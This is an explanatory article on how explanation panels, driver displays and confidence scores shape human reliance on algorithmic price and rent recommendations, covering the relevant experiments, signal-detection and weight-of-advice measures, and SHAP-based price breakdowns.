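# How explanations and confidence displays affect reliance on algorithmic price recommendations

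## Price recommendations, overrides and the reasons shown beside them

Hotels, landlords and retailers often have thousands of prices to set, and many use software to help. A statistical model in the software uses data such as past sales, current bookings and competitors' prices to produce a recommendation, which is a price or value for one item, such as a room on a particular night, a flat or a winter coat. A staff member then accepts the recommendation, sets a different price (an override) or keeps the old price. Many products also show reasons beside the recommended price to help staff judge it, though experiments on people working with AI have often not found that explanations improve their judgment.

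### From recommendation to price

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed millions of recommendations from a revenue management company for nine hotels, along with the prices managers set and the bookings that followed. Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, but to set a different price they had to open other screens and type it in. They changed the price of a given room and date about once a month, while the recommendation changed about four times as often, so they usually left the price alone when a new recommendation arrived. When they did change a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time.

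That share rose to 95% when the recommended price differed from the current price by more than 10%. Garcia and colleagues argue that large changes prompt even very busy managers to act, and that these managers accept the recommendation.

Other firms leave more to the software. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues report that algorithms price the vast majority of products at the online fashion retailer Zalando, while managers monitor the results and can override them. Some pricing companies set the software to apply any change within an agreed range and require approval only for changes outside it. Former employees of the software company RealPage told ProPublica that American landlords implemented about 90% of its rent recommendations. That figure measures something different from the hotels' 84%, which leaves out every recommendation that managers ignored.

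### Why firms keep the person

Most firms still let managers override their data-driven tools because managers may have private information, meaning facts that the model's data do not contain, according to *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), a study at a car-parts retailer. Firms also worry about leaving automatic pricing unsupervised. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, cite a textbook that automatic pricing pushed to $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for £0.01, which cost some small vendors up to £100,000.

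Being able to override the software also makes people more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use algorithms if they can modify them, even slightly. The same seems to be true of pricing. In the experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants delegated more of their pricing when they could override the algorithm.

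For many American landlords, the right to override is now also legally protected. The federal government sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software used landlords' confidential data to align rents. Under the settlement, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage may not impede a landlord who wants to reject or override a recommended price, or offer incentives to accept one. Any feature that accepts prices automatically must use limits that the landlord sets individually. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The terms are meant to promote competition between landlords, so they protect the right to override but include nothing to improve the quality of overrides.

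Overrides may not be very good. Garcia and colleagues estimated how much hotels could reduce their expected loss from mispricing, compared with never changing their prices. Managers working with recommendations reduced the loss by only 1 to 2%. Letting the software set prices directly would have reduced it by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel, even without using anything the managers knew. About 80% of the gain came from changing prices more often. These figures are simulations from an economic model of nine hotels. In the estimates behind them, managers had access to potentially very precise private information but rarely used it.

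Managers also had some reason to be wary of the recommendations. By the same estimates, these overstated the warranted price change by about a fifth, because a larger change is more likely to get a busy manager to act. When managers typed in their own prices, they moved them by about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation, and part of that gap may be a sensible correction for the overstatement.

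### A rent screen

Picture a leasing manager who opens the pricing software to set the rent on an empty one-bedroom flat. The screen is invented, though real products show every kind of panel on it. The recommended rent is $2,140 a month. Around that number are:

- a driver display, which lists the factors that raised or lowered the recommended rent, each with its contribution;
- three comparables, which are similar flats with known rents, there as a reference for the recommended one;
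- a confidence display, which states how sure the model is of this one recommendation. It can be a score or a probability. Here it is a 90% range, from $2,040 to $2,240.

The manager also knows that the city is about to dig up the street outside, and that the work will last six months. The model's data don't include this. Every panel on the screen may be accurate and the comparables may be well chosen, but none of them take the roadworks into account.

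Whether $2,140 is a wrong recommendation depends on what the manager would have done without it. Suppose she would have asked $2,060 and found a tenant at once, bringing in $24,720 over the next twelve months. If the noise keeps the flat empty for a month at $2,140, it brings in eleven months' rent, or $23,540. The recommendation is then wrong in the sense that it earns $1,180 less than the price she would otherwise have set. The screen would look the same if the flat faced a rear courtyard and tenants didn't mind the works. In that case the flat would let immediately at $2,140 and bring in $25,680 over the year, so cutting the rent to $2,060 would lose $960.

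### Relying too much and too little

Accepting a wrong recommendation is overreliance, and overriding a sound one is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on people who decide with AI advice, defines the two in much the same way but uses the terms "correct" and "incorrect" advice. Those terms suit tasks with a known answer, which setting a rent doesn't have, so a recommended rent has to be judged against the manager's own price. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes a wider usage in which overreliance also covers handing a decision to an AI system that should not be making it.

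Automation bias, one of two tendencies that lead to these errors, is accepting machine advice without enough checking. The leasing manager shows it if she accepts the recommendations for forty flats in a row without considering the street. It does no harm on flats where the recommendation is sound, so it can go unnoticed for a long time when the software is good.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject machine advice after seeing it err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after watching both make the same mistake. Participants often chose the human even after seeing the algorithm do better overall. A manager whose last recommended rent left a flat empty for weeks might start to override every recommendation, including those that would have done well.

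Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude towards a system and reliance as observable behaviour. A manager who distrusts the software may still accept its prices because she has no time to do anything else. Asking staff whether they like or trust a display therefore reveals little about how it affects their prices.

A firm should want the person who reviews its price recommendations to be able to accept sound ones and override wrong ones. A count of overrides cannot measure this ability, because two managers who override equally often may be overriding quite different recommendations.

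### What pricing products display

RoomPriceGenie sells pricing software to more than 4,000 hotels, according to a press release (Hospitality Net, *RoomPriceGenie Enhances Revenue Management Transparency with Price Explanations*). Its product already broke each price down into factors. In April 2026 the company added a short written explanation for every date in the calendar (RoomPriceGenie, *Understand what's driving your hotel prices without the guesswork*, 2026). The text covers factors such as occupancy, the pace of recent bookings and market demand. It also flags when the hotel's own settings, such as an old price cap, are holding the price down.

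That last feature could help someone catch a bad price, but RoomPriceGenie mostly claims other benefits for the explanations as a whole. It tells hoteliers that they will spend less time validating each recommendation, that they will be less likely to override prices "unnecessarily", and that they can feel confident in a price "without having to think twice". The announcement gives no figures for these claims. A drop in overrides would be good only if the overrides hoteliers stopped making were the bad ones.

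ApartmentIQ sells Daylight, a pricing product for rental housing. The company's *Price with confidence, not a black box* describes a recommended rent for every unit, which a user can open to see the comparables, concessions (discounts to new tenants) and market signals behind it. Its *Why You Need Explainable AI in Revenue Management* (2025) adds that such tools show how much each driver influenced the recommendation. In the company's example, the software proposes raising the rent on a two-bedroom unit from $1,800 to $1,855, with the explanation that comparable units recently rented for more and that the same floor plan has leased three days faster at a slightly higher rent.

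ApartmentIQ claims that these displays let teams spot errors and biases in the model, and also let them decide "immediately" instead of spending hours on their own analysis. These claims could both be true of different recommendations, but they are hard to reconcile for the same one, because during those hours a team might notice something the model missed, such as roadworks.

Vendors make more modest claims for confidence displays. Clear Capital's *Rental AVM*, an automated rent estimate used by lenders and property managers, includes ranked comparables and a confidence score. The company suggests using the score to identify properties that may need additional review. This gives reviewers a place to start, but a score computed from the model's own data can't flag a street missing from that data.

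### Two expectations

Ideally, reasons help staff decide when to override a recommended price. For example, the manager might see nothing about the street in the rent screen's driver display, conclude that the $2,140 doesn't account for the works there, and lower the rent. On another flat, she might be about to lower the rent because winter is a slow season, see that the model has already adjusted for the season, and leave the price alone. The display would prevent overreliance in the first case and underreliance in the second by showing her which factors the model had counted.

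A sceptic would expect reasons only to make accepting the recommendation feel justified. On this view, the same manager sees a list of sensible factors, three flats at similar rents and a fairly narrow range. These cover only what the model has data on, and don't prompt her to think about anything else. They also give her an answer if the owner asks why the rent is $2,140. So she accepts the recommendation a little faster and more comfortably than if she had seen only the number.

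Both the hopeful and the sceptical view are consistent with staff accepting more sound recommendations once the reasons appear. If the hopeful view is right, staff should accept wrong recommendations less often, and if the sceptical view is right, at least as often. Revenue alone can't show which is right, because if the software is right about most flats, a display that persuades staff to accept every recommendation may raise income even while the flat on the dug-up street stands empty. Displays can also make staff less willing to accept recommendations, since one odd-looking factor might make a manager doubt a good price.

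*AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), a Stanford HAI article on research outside pricing, reported that in "paper after paper" explanations had failed to reduce overreliance on AI. It also described a set of maze-solving experiments in which explanations did reduce overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was much easier to check than the task itself. This exception suggests that the design of the display matters.

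More recent findings are mixed. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that objectively measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and found only 22. The interventions tested improved reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices as participants. A leasing manager who knows what is about to happen outside the building could plausibly do better than they did, although with forty flats to price she may have little time to consider each recommendation.

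## How better-targeted overrides are measured

To tell whether a new display has made staff better at choosing which recommendations to override, a firm needs two rates: the share of sound recommendations that staff accept (*a*) and the share of wrong ones that they accept (*b*). A count of overrides isn't enough. Underreliance means that *a* is low, and overreliance means that *b* is high.

The simplest measure of discrimination is the difference, a − b. Someone who accepts everything has a = b = 100%, and someone who decides on each price by tossing a coin has a = b = 50%. Both score zero because neither distinguishes sound recommendations from wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 100 percentage points.

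### Separating ability from willingness to accept

However, the difference a − b also changes when people merely become more willing to accept. As acceptance approaches 100%, the two rates converge, however good the person's judgment is. Signal-detection theory can separate ability from willingness. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes the theory's model, in which an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to people who accept or reject AI advice.

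For a leasing manager it works like this. Each recommended rent leaves her with some impression of how good it is. Sound recommendations make a better impression on average, but there is overlap, so some wrong ones look fine and some sound ones look odd. She accepts every recommendation that looks better than her threshold. If the impressions within each group follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread, then a and b are enough to work out her ability and her threshold:

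d′ = z(a) − z(b)

c = −½ × [z(a) + z(b)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she can't tell sound recommendations from wrong ones. If d′ is 1 and her threshold is neutral, she would accept about 69% of sound recommendations and override about 69% of wrong ones. The threshold, c, is negative for someone who accepts recommendations readily and positive for someone who is reluctant to accept them.

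These formulas need a fair amount of data. If a manager has seen only five wrong recommendations and accepted them all, b is 100%, z(b) is infinite and her d′ is meaningless. And if the two curves have different spreads, d′ changes as the threshold moves, although it is meant to be independent of the threshold.

### A thousand recommendations

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are sound and 200 are wrong. Overriding a sound one costs the firm $10, and accepting a wrong one costs $60. Without a display, staff accept 80% of the sound recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. With the display, they accept 90% of the sound ones and 75% of the wrong ones.

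| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted, of 800 | 640 | 720 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, of 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Correct decisions | 720 | 770 |
| Justified overrides | 80 of 240 (33%) | 50 of 130 (38%) |
| a − b | 20 points | 15 points |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Threshold, c | −0.55 | −0.98 |
| Total loss | $8,800 | $9,800 |

The display changed d′ by only 0.02, which is too small to distinguish from noise when the standard error is about 0.1. It mainly shifted the threshold, so staff accept more recommendations, both sound and wrong. They accept 30 more wrong ones at $60 each, which costs $1,800, and stop overriding 80 sound ones, which saves only $800. The firm loses $1,000 overall, even though the number of correct decisions and the share of overrides that were justified both rise.

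The share of justified overrides rose because staff cut unjustified overrides by a larger proportion than justified ones. The share also depends on how often the software is wrong. If 400 of the 1,000 recommendations had been wrong, staff with no display and the same a and b would have made 280 overrides, 57% of them justified, without any improvement in their judgment.

A different display might leave a at 80% but cut b to 45%. Staff would then make 750 correct decisions, fewer than the 770 above, but lose only $7,000. Their d′ would be 0.97. Ranking the two displays by correct decisions would put the one with larger losses first.

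Accepting more recommendations can sometimes save money, though. If accepting a wrong one cost less than about $27, the original display would reduce losses without improving discrimination. At $60, staff accept far too many even without the display, and the display makes them accept more. Overriding all 1,000 recommendations would cost $8,000, which is less than staff lose with or without the display. For a given d′, the threshold that minimizes losses is the natural logarithm of (200 × $60) ÷ (800 × $10), divided by d′. When d′ is 0.59, that threshold is about +0.69. Staff would then accept only about 35% of the sound recommendations and 16% of the wrong ones, and lose about $7,200.

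### The person's own answer

Measuring better-targeted overrides requires knowing what the manager would have charged without the software, since a recommendation is wrong only if it does worse than that. Researchers can ask participants for a first answer before showing them the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did so. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a common scoring method that counts only cases where either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both, and checks whether the person switched. When the first answer already matches the advice, agreement can't be used to measure reliance.

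Sixteen of the 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure clearly shows whether people relied on the AI. For example, a manager who would have asked $2,140 anyway raises the agreement rate when the AI recommends that price, even though she didn't rely on it. The problem is worse on a live pricing screen, because the recommendation often appears before the manager has settled on her own price.

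### Weight of advice

A rent is a number, so the manager can also move part of the way towards the recommendation. Weight of advice captures this:

weight of advice = (final price − first price) ÷ (recommended price − first price)

If a user first thinks of $2,060, sees a recommended $2,140 and settles on $2,100, she has moved $40 of a possible $80, so the weight she gave the recommendation is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the recommendation and 1 if she adopts it. It is undefined when her first price equals the recommendation, and erratic when the two are very close, because a change of a few dollars can then produce a huge weight.

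When the task is to estimate a value and the person's errors are independent of the model's, the best weight on the recommendation is the variance of the person's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. If the manager is typically off by $100 and the model by $50, the best weight is 10,000 ÷ 12,500, or 0.8. Moving only part of the way toward the recommendation can therefore be sensible, and a study that counts every answer short of the recommendation as a rejection will miss this.

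An average weight, like an acceptance rate, doesn't separate reliance on good recommendations from reliance on bad ones. If a display raises the average from 0.4 to 0.6, people may have moved further towards good recommendations, bad ones or both. A study has to report the weight separately for recommendations that were better than the person's first estimate and for those that weren't.

### An ideal decision-maker as benchmark

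Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people's payoffs with two benchmarks. The upper benchmark is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the one with the better expected payoff. The lower benchmark is the payoff of the better of two simple policies, always using the person's answer or always using the AI's.

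To find out where people lose money, Guo and colleagues require the ideal decision-maker to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real participants did, while still choosing the best cases in which to accept it. The resulting drop in the ideal decision-maker's earnings is the *reliance loss*, which comes from accepting too often or too rarely. The remaining gap between this constrained ideal and the real participants is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from accepting in the wrong cases.

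In the example of the 1,000 recommendations, we make the generous assumption that the ideal decision-maker can spot every wrong one and so loses nothing when free to choose. Without the display, staff accepted 760 recommendations. Since 800 were sound, an ideal decision-maker who had to accept 760 would accept only sound ones and override the other 40 sound ones, losing $400. So $400 of the staff's $8,800 loss is reliance loss and $8,400 is discrimination loss. With the display, staff accepted 870. An ideal decision-maker who had to accept that many would accept all 800 sound ones and 70 wrong ones, losing $4,200. That $4,200 is reliance loss, and the remaining $5,600 of the staff's loss is discrimination loss.

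With the display, the discrimination loss fell but d′ stayed flat. The loss fell because people who accept nearly every recommendation have fewer choices left to get wrong. The framework shows well where money was lost, but a smaller discrimination loss is weak evidence of better judgment when acceptance has also risen.

Guo and colleagues used it to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations failed to help because people over-relied on the AI. Participants accepted the AI's answers somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting in the wrong cases, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. If that holds for pricing, telling staff to be more sceptical in general would achieve little, and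 they would need help identifying which recommendations to doubt.

### The outcome of the price not chosen

Laboratory researchers can calculate all these measures because they know the right answer to every question. Nobody knows the right rent for a flat. If the manager accepts $2,140, she finds out how long the flat takes to let at that price, but not what it would have earned at $2,060. Valuations are easier to score because a house eventually sells, and its sale price can stand in for its true value.

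Comparing accepted recommendations with overridden ones doesn't solve the problem, since staff choose which ones to override. In the rent screen example, the manager overrides the recommendation for the flat beside the roadworks, lets it at $2,060 and takes $24,720 over the year. She accepts the recommended $2,140 for the flat on the rear courtyard and takes $25,680. Both decisions were right. The override gained $1,180, because the flat by the roadworks would have brought in only $23,540 at the recommended rent, but comparing the two flats' income makes it look like a $960 loss.

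A firm can learn more by blocking some overrides, as the car-parts retailer did in its field experiment. If it picks them at random, the difference in profit between allowed and blocked overrides shows what overriding is worth on average. The firm still can't tell which individual overrides were justified, so it can't simply count a and b. It can also estimate the missing outcomes with an economic model, as Garcia and colleagues did for hotels, but the accuracy of the scores then depends on the model.

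A firm can also randomise the display itself and compare profits. In the example above, this would show the extra $1,000 loss, but not whether staff had become worse at judging recommendations or just more willing to accept them. Those two problems have different remedies.

### What the pooled experiments found

Most of the evidence therefore comes from tasks with known answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

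When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves. In one experiment they cite, people identified birds with 81% accuracy alone, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 90%. When the task was detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the same kind of AI advice was again 73% accurate, and the two together reached 69%.

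Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention elsewhere. That is reasonable for overall performance, but a display can raise both a and b while leaving accuracy about the same, and overall scores won't show this. The analysis also compares experiments that differ in many other ways, so it could miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues also call for measures that account for how harmful different errors are.

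A newer analysis by the same team suggests otherwise. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This correlation is exploratory, and the team excluded experiments with simple predictive models, which are closer to most pricing software. The 2024 result is therefore probably the better guide to driver displays and confidence scores, while the new one may be more relevant to written explanations.

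Most research on explanations has not measured whether they help people override the right recommendations. Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 user studies and found that most experiments that tested acceptance of AI advice showed explanations increasing it. Only a few studies looked at whether people caught the AI's errors. A small portion measured task performance, with conflicting results. Most were online experiments, many with mock-ups in place of a working AI system. Both the hopeful and the sceptical view of explanations predict higher acceptance, so these studies provide less evidence about whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad than their number suggests.

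Berger and colleagues come closest to measuring discrimination directly. Across ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and fake-review detection, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a threshold of about +0.63. These people discriminated poorly and, unlike the staff in the example, were reluctant to accept advice. Because the AI was right in most disagreements, a display that only made them more willing to accept its advice would have raised their accuracy.

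Four of the datasets also included explanations, in 16 versions covering more than 50,000 decisions. Berger and colleagues expected that explanations might raise d′ and make people more willing to accept, but found no clear overall pattern in either measure. None of the tasks involved prices.

### Do long runs of tasks cause overreliance?

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, raise the more basic doubt that participants in laboratory studies may get tired and start agreeing with whatever the AI suggests. They list seven earlier studies that found overreliance after giving each participant 20 to 50 similar tasks.

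The researchers had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options, with a model's prediction shown above the text. Some participants also saw the words that had influenced the prediction. The biographies came in blocks of five, each with exactly one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. One group did all 50 in a single session, while the other did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks.

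In three of the four conditions, agreement with wrong predictions rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. Participants also sped up. In the single-session group, the time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10.

If fatigue were the cause, short sessions should have reduced overreliance, but they didn't clearly do so. Overreliance fell slightly among people who had short sessions and no explanations, but with about a dozen people per condition, that could easily be noise. Participants also complained about having so many sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiresome. People may instead come to trust an AI system as they use it, however the work is arranged, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether fatigue or growing trust is the cause.

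A run of 50 tasks may be a poor model of the job for a doctor who consults an AI system a few times a day, but it is fairly realistic for a leasing manager who has forty flats to price in a morning. If long runs do cause overreliance, they probably also cause it in leasing managers with that workload.

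## Showing the factors behind a price

With forty flats to price in a morning, a leasing manager needs reasons that she can check in seconds. A driver display seems to suit her, because it is a short sum that ends in the recommended rent. The one on the invented rent screen reads:

| | |
|---|---|
| Base rent | $2,000 |
| High occupancy | +$90 |
| Season | +$70 |
| Floor | −$20 |
| Recommended rent | $2,140 |

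What she can learn from these lines depends on how the software arrived at them.

### How the software calculates each contribution

A linear model multiplies the value of each factor by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used one with only two factors to price flats on New York's Upper West Side:

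price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The driver display here shows the full model, which prices a 750-square-foot flat with one bathroom at $350,000 + $750,000 − $260,000, or $840,000.

The rent screen starts from an average flat instead of from zero, so each line shows the effect of a difference from the average. If the rent model is linear and adds $15 for each percentage point of occupancy, a building that is 6 points fuller than average gets +$90. The choice of starting point doesn't change the price, but it can change the sign of a contribution. If the average New York flat had 1.5 bathrooms, a display that started from the average would show a single bathroom as −$175,000, while the formula above shows it as +$350,000.

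More complex models have no fixed coefficient to show for each factor, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. For example, a full building might justify a larger rent increase in a busy season than in a quiet one. SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the two most popular ways to show the factors behind such a model's prices, according to *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023). It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. It starts from the model's average rent, fills in the facts about this flat one at a time, and records how much the rent changes at each step. Because these changes depend on the order, SHAP averages them over every possible order.

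Suppose the rent model gives these average rents when only some of the facts are filled in:

| Facts filled in | Average rent |
|---|---|
| None | $2,000 |
| Occupancy only | $2,060 |
| Season only | $2,040 |
| Occupancy and season | $2,160 |

Occupancy adds $60 if it comes before the season and $120 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so occupancy's contribution is the average, $90. The season adds either $40 or $100, which averages to $70. If the floor takes off $20 regardless of the order, the total is $2,140.

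For a model with m factors, the contribution of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group of factors S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of factors in the group. v(S) is the average rent with only the factors in S filled in, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those factors come before i. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software often estimates the average from a sample.

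Because the $90 attributed to occupancy is an average, a manager who uses it to correct the recommendation can get the wrong rent. Suppose she knows that the occupancy figure is out of date and that the building is about as full as average. She might subtract the $90 and ask $2,050. But once the season is filled in, occupancy accounts for $120 of the rent, so entering the right figure would lower the recommendation to around $2,020.

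The other popular method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the flat's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. It can give somewhat different contributions for the same rent, so a driver display is only one of several reasonable accounts of a complex model.

### What the sum leaves out

The contributions add up to the recommended rent even if that rent is a poor one. They show how the model calculated $2,140, but not what tenants will pay. The roadworks aren't listed at all, because the model has no data on them.

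The contribution shown for each factor reflects a pattern in past data and doesn't establish a cause. Even if the display lists "High occupancy, +$90", filling the flat next door wouldn't necessarily raise the value of this one.

A driver display can still expose a wrong input or an implausible weight, although an omission like the roadworks is harder to spot. If the manager knows that a third of the building is empty, the words "high occupancy" should make her suspicious. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), where participants estimated house prices, salaries and energy use, one complained that the model put too much weight on education for someone with 25 years of work experience.

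The New York model adds $350,000 per bathroom, an implausible weight that anyone could spot. It works tolerably well for most flats, since flats with more bathrooms tend to be better in other ways, but it is absurd for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. If driver displays help people catch bad prices, a display that shows the $350,000 should help here.

### Four experiments with New York flats

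Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 lay people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

The first experiment, with 1,250 people, varied whether the model had two factors or eight, and whether participants saw its coefficients and the resulting sum (the clear version) or only its price (the black box). That made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat. For every flat but one, the model's price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, was the same in all four versions, so differences between the groups came almost entirely from the presentation.

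Participants practised on ten flats, learning the true price after each. Then they priced twelve more without feedback. For each, they guessed the model's price, saw it, and then estimated what the flat had sold for. The first ten of these twelve flats were ordinary. The eleventh was a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, which the two-factor model priced at $1.19 million and which had sold for $649,000. The twelfth was an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million, and $1,050,000 of that was for bathrooms.

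People who saw the clear two-factor version were the best at guessing the model's price, so they had understood it. They were also slightly more confident in it than people with the eight-factor black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not follow it more closely on the ordinary flats (p = 0.5). People in all four groups did better on these flats than people without a model but worse than the model alone, so following it more closely would have improved their results.

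For the three-bathroom flat, people who saw the clear versions of the model stayed closer to its mistaken $1.5 million estimate than people who saw the black boxes, even though the clear versions showed the source of the error.

For the two-bathroom flat, the clear versions made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's price, but they made those estimates less accurate. This is possible because the first measure is the same for estimates equally far above and below the model's price, and only the lower estimates were improvements. People who had no model priced this flat more accurately than any group that had one.

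The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused the first group. The results were much the same.

In both experiments, people who saw the clear eight-factor version were the worst at guessing the model's price for ordinary flats, strayed furthest from it when they should have followed it, and gave the least accurate estimates of their own. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. But most commercial displays of price factors probably look more like the eight-factor version than the two-factor one. Together with the three-bathroom flat result, the comparison suggests that a detailed display can make people worse at telling good recommendations from bad ones, which is a more serious problem than only making them more willing to accept recommendations.

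There is also a theoretical reason why showing more factors might hurt. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) simulated the valuation of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, each with 44 characteristics. When characteristics were correlated, showing a naive simulated user more of them could increase their losses. No people took part, so the simulation shows only that the effect is possible.

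The third experiment changed the order of events by having its 1,000 participants estimate the prices of all twelve flats before they had heard of any model. They then went through the flats again with the model's price and their own first estimate on the screen. This let the researchers calculate the weight of advice, which was no higher for the clear two-factor model than for the eight-factor black box (p = 0.2). Relabelling the black box as a human expert made no difference either. This time, people who saw the clear versions corrected the model's prices for the unusual flats as well as everyone else did.

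The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested whether the clear display had been distracting people from the flat. It used only the two-factor model and two unusual flats: the three-bathroom flat from before and a second flat of only 350 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.1 million. Half of the participants saw a red message above each of these flats about its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account.

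Here is how the clear display affected people's corrections on the 726-square-foot flat with three bathrooms:

| Experiment | Effect of the clear display | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | Smaller corrections | 0.003 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections | < 0.001 |
| 3. Own estimate first | No significant difference | 0.85 |
| 4. No warning | Smaller corrections | < 0.001 |
| 4. With warning | No significant difference | 0.996 |

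The pattern was the same for the smaller flat in the fourth experiment. The warning also made people move further from the model's price overall for both flats (p < 0.001).

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, since people busy with coefficients may overlook an odd flat. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's price still on the screen. Those who had seen the clear version guessed that price well, so they guessed high when the model overpriced a flat. Those with a black box often assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and had a better anchor for their final estimate.

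The harm remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it. The success of the warning is more consistent with information overload. The third experiment is harder to interpret because it removed the guess and added a first estimate at the same time, so it doesn't show which change helped. Its result is still encouraging for anyone who wants staff to name a price before they see the recommendation.

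The warning also worked only because the researchers knew which flats were odd. Software could flag unusual combinations in its own data, as the researchers propose, but it could not flag the roadworks, which are not in that data.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a leasing manager. She would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat without help, and she is used to reading the display. In *Comparables XAI*, the participants who struggled to make sense of linear factors were the less technical ones. But the people in the imaginary New York market had only a dozen flats to look at and no other tasks.

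### Later tests on house prices

The New York participants saw all of a model's workings, whereas most displays of price factors show only how much each factor contributes. Two more recent studies tested SHAP on house prices, again with lay people.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate the value of Dutch houses. One group saw only the model's price and another also saw SHAP contributions. Two more groups saw counterfactual explanations, which list changes to the house that would lower the model's price by €50,000. One of these groups saw exact values and the other saw ranges.

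All participants priced 20 houses with the model's help and learned the true value after each one. SHAP contributions did not significantly improve their estimates (p = 0.16). Later, for each of 30 houses, participants chose whether to let the model set the price or set it themselves. Those who had seen SHAP contributions chose the model about as often as those who had seen no explanation.

People who saw counterfactuals with ranges gave more accurate estimates than the group without explanations and delegated more decisions to the model. However, all four groups used the same model, so the study can't show whether the extra reliance was on houses the model priced accurately. The kinds of explanation also didn't differ significantly from each other, so it is too early to say that counterfactuals with ranges work better than SHAP.

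Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, asked whether showing the factors behind a price helps when the display points to what the person doesn't know. They had 421 people price houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with a model. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on meaningless scales. One model used all six facts, so it had information that participants could see but not understand.

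People who saw only this model's price cut their average error by 5.96 percentage points. Those who also saw SHAP contributions cut it by 5.88 points, which is no improvement over the price alone. A third group saw the same contributions with some highlighted, and cut their error by 6.94 points.
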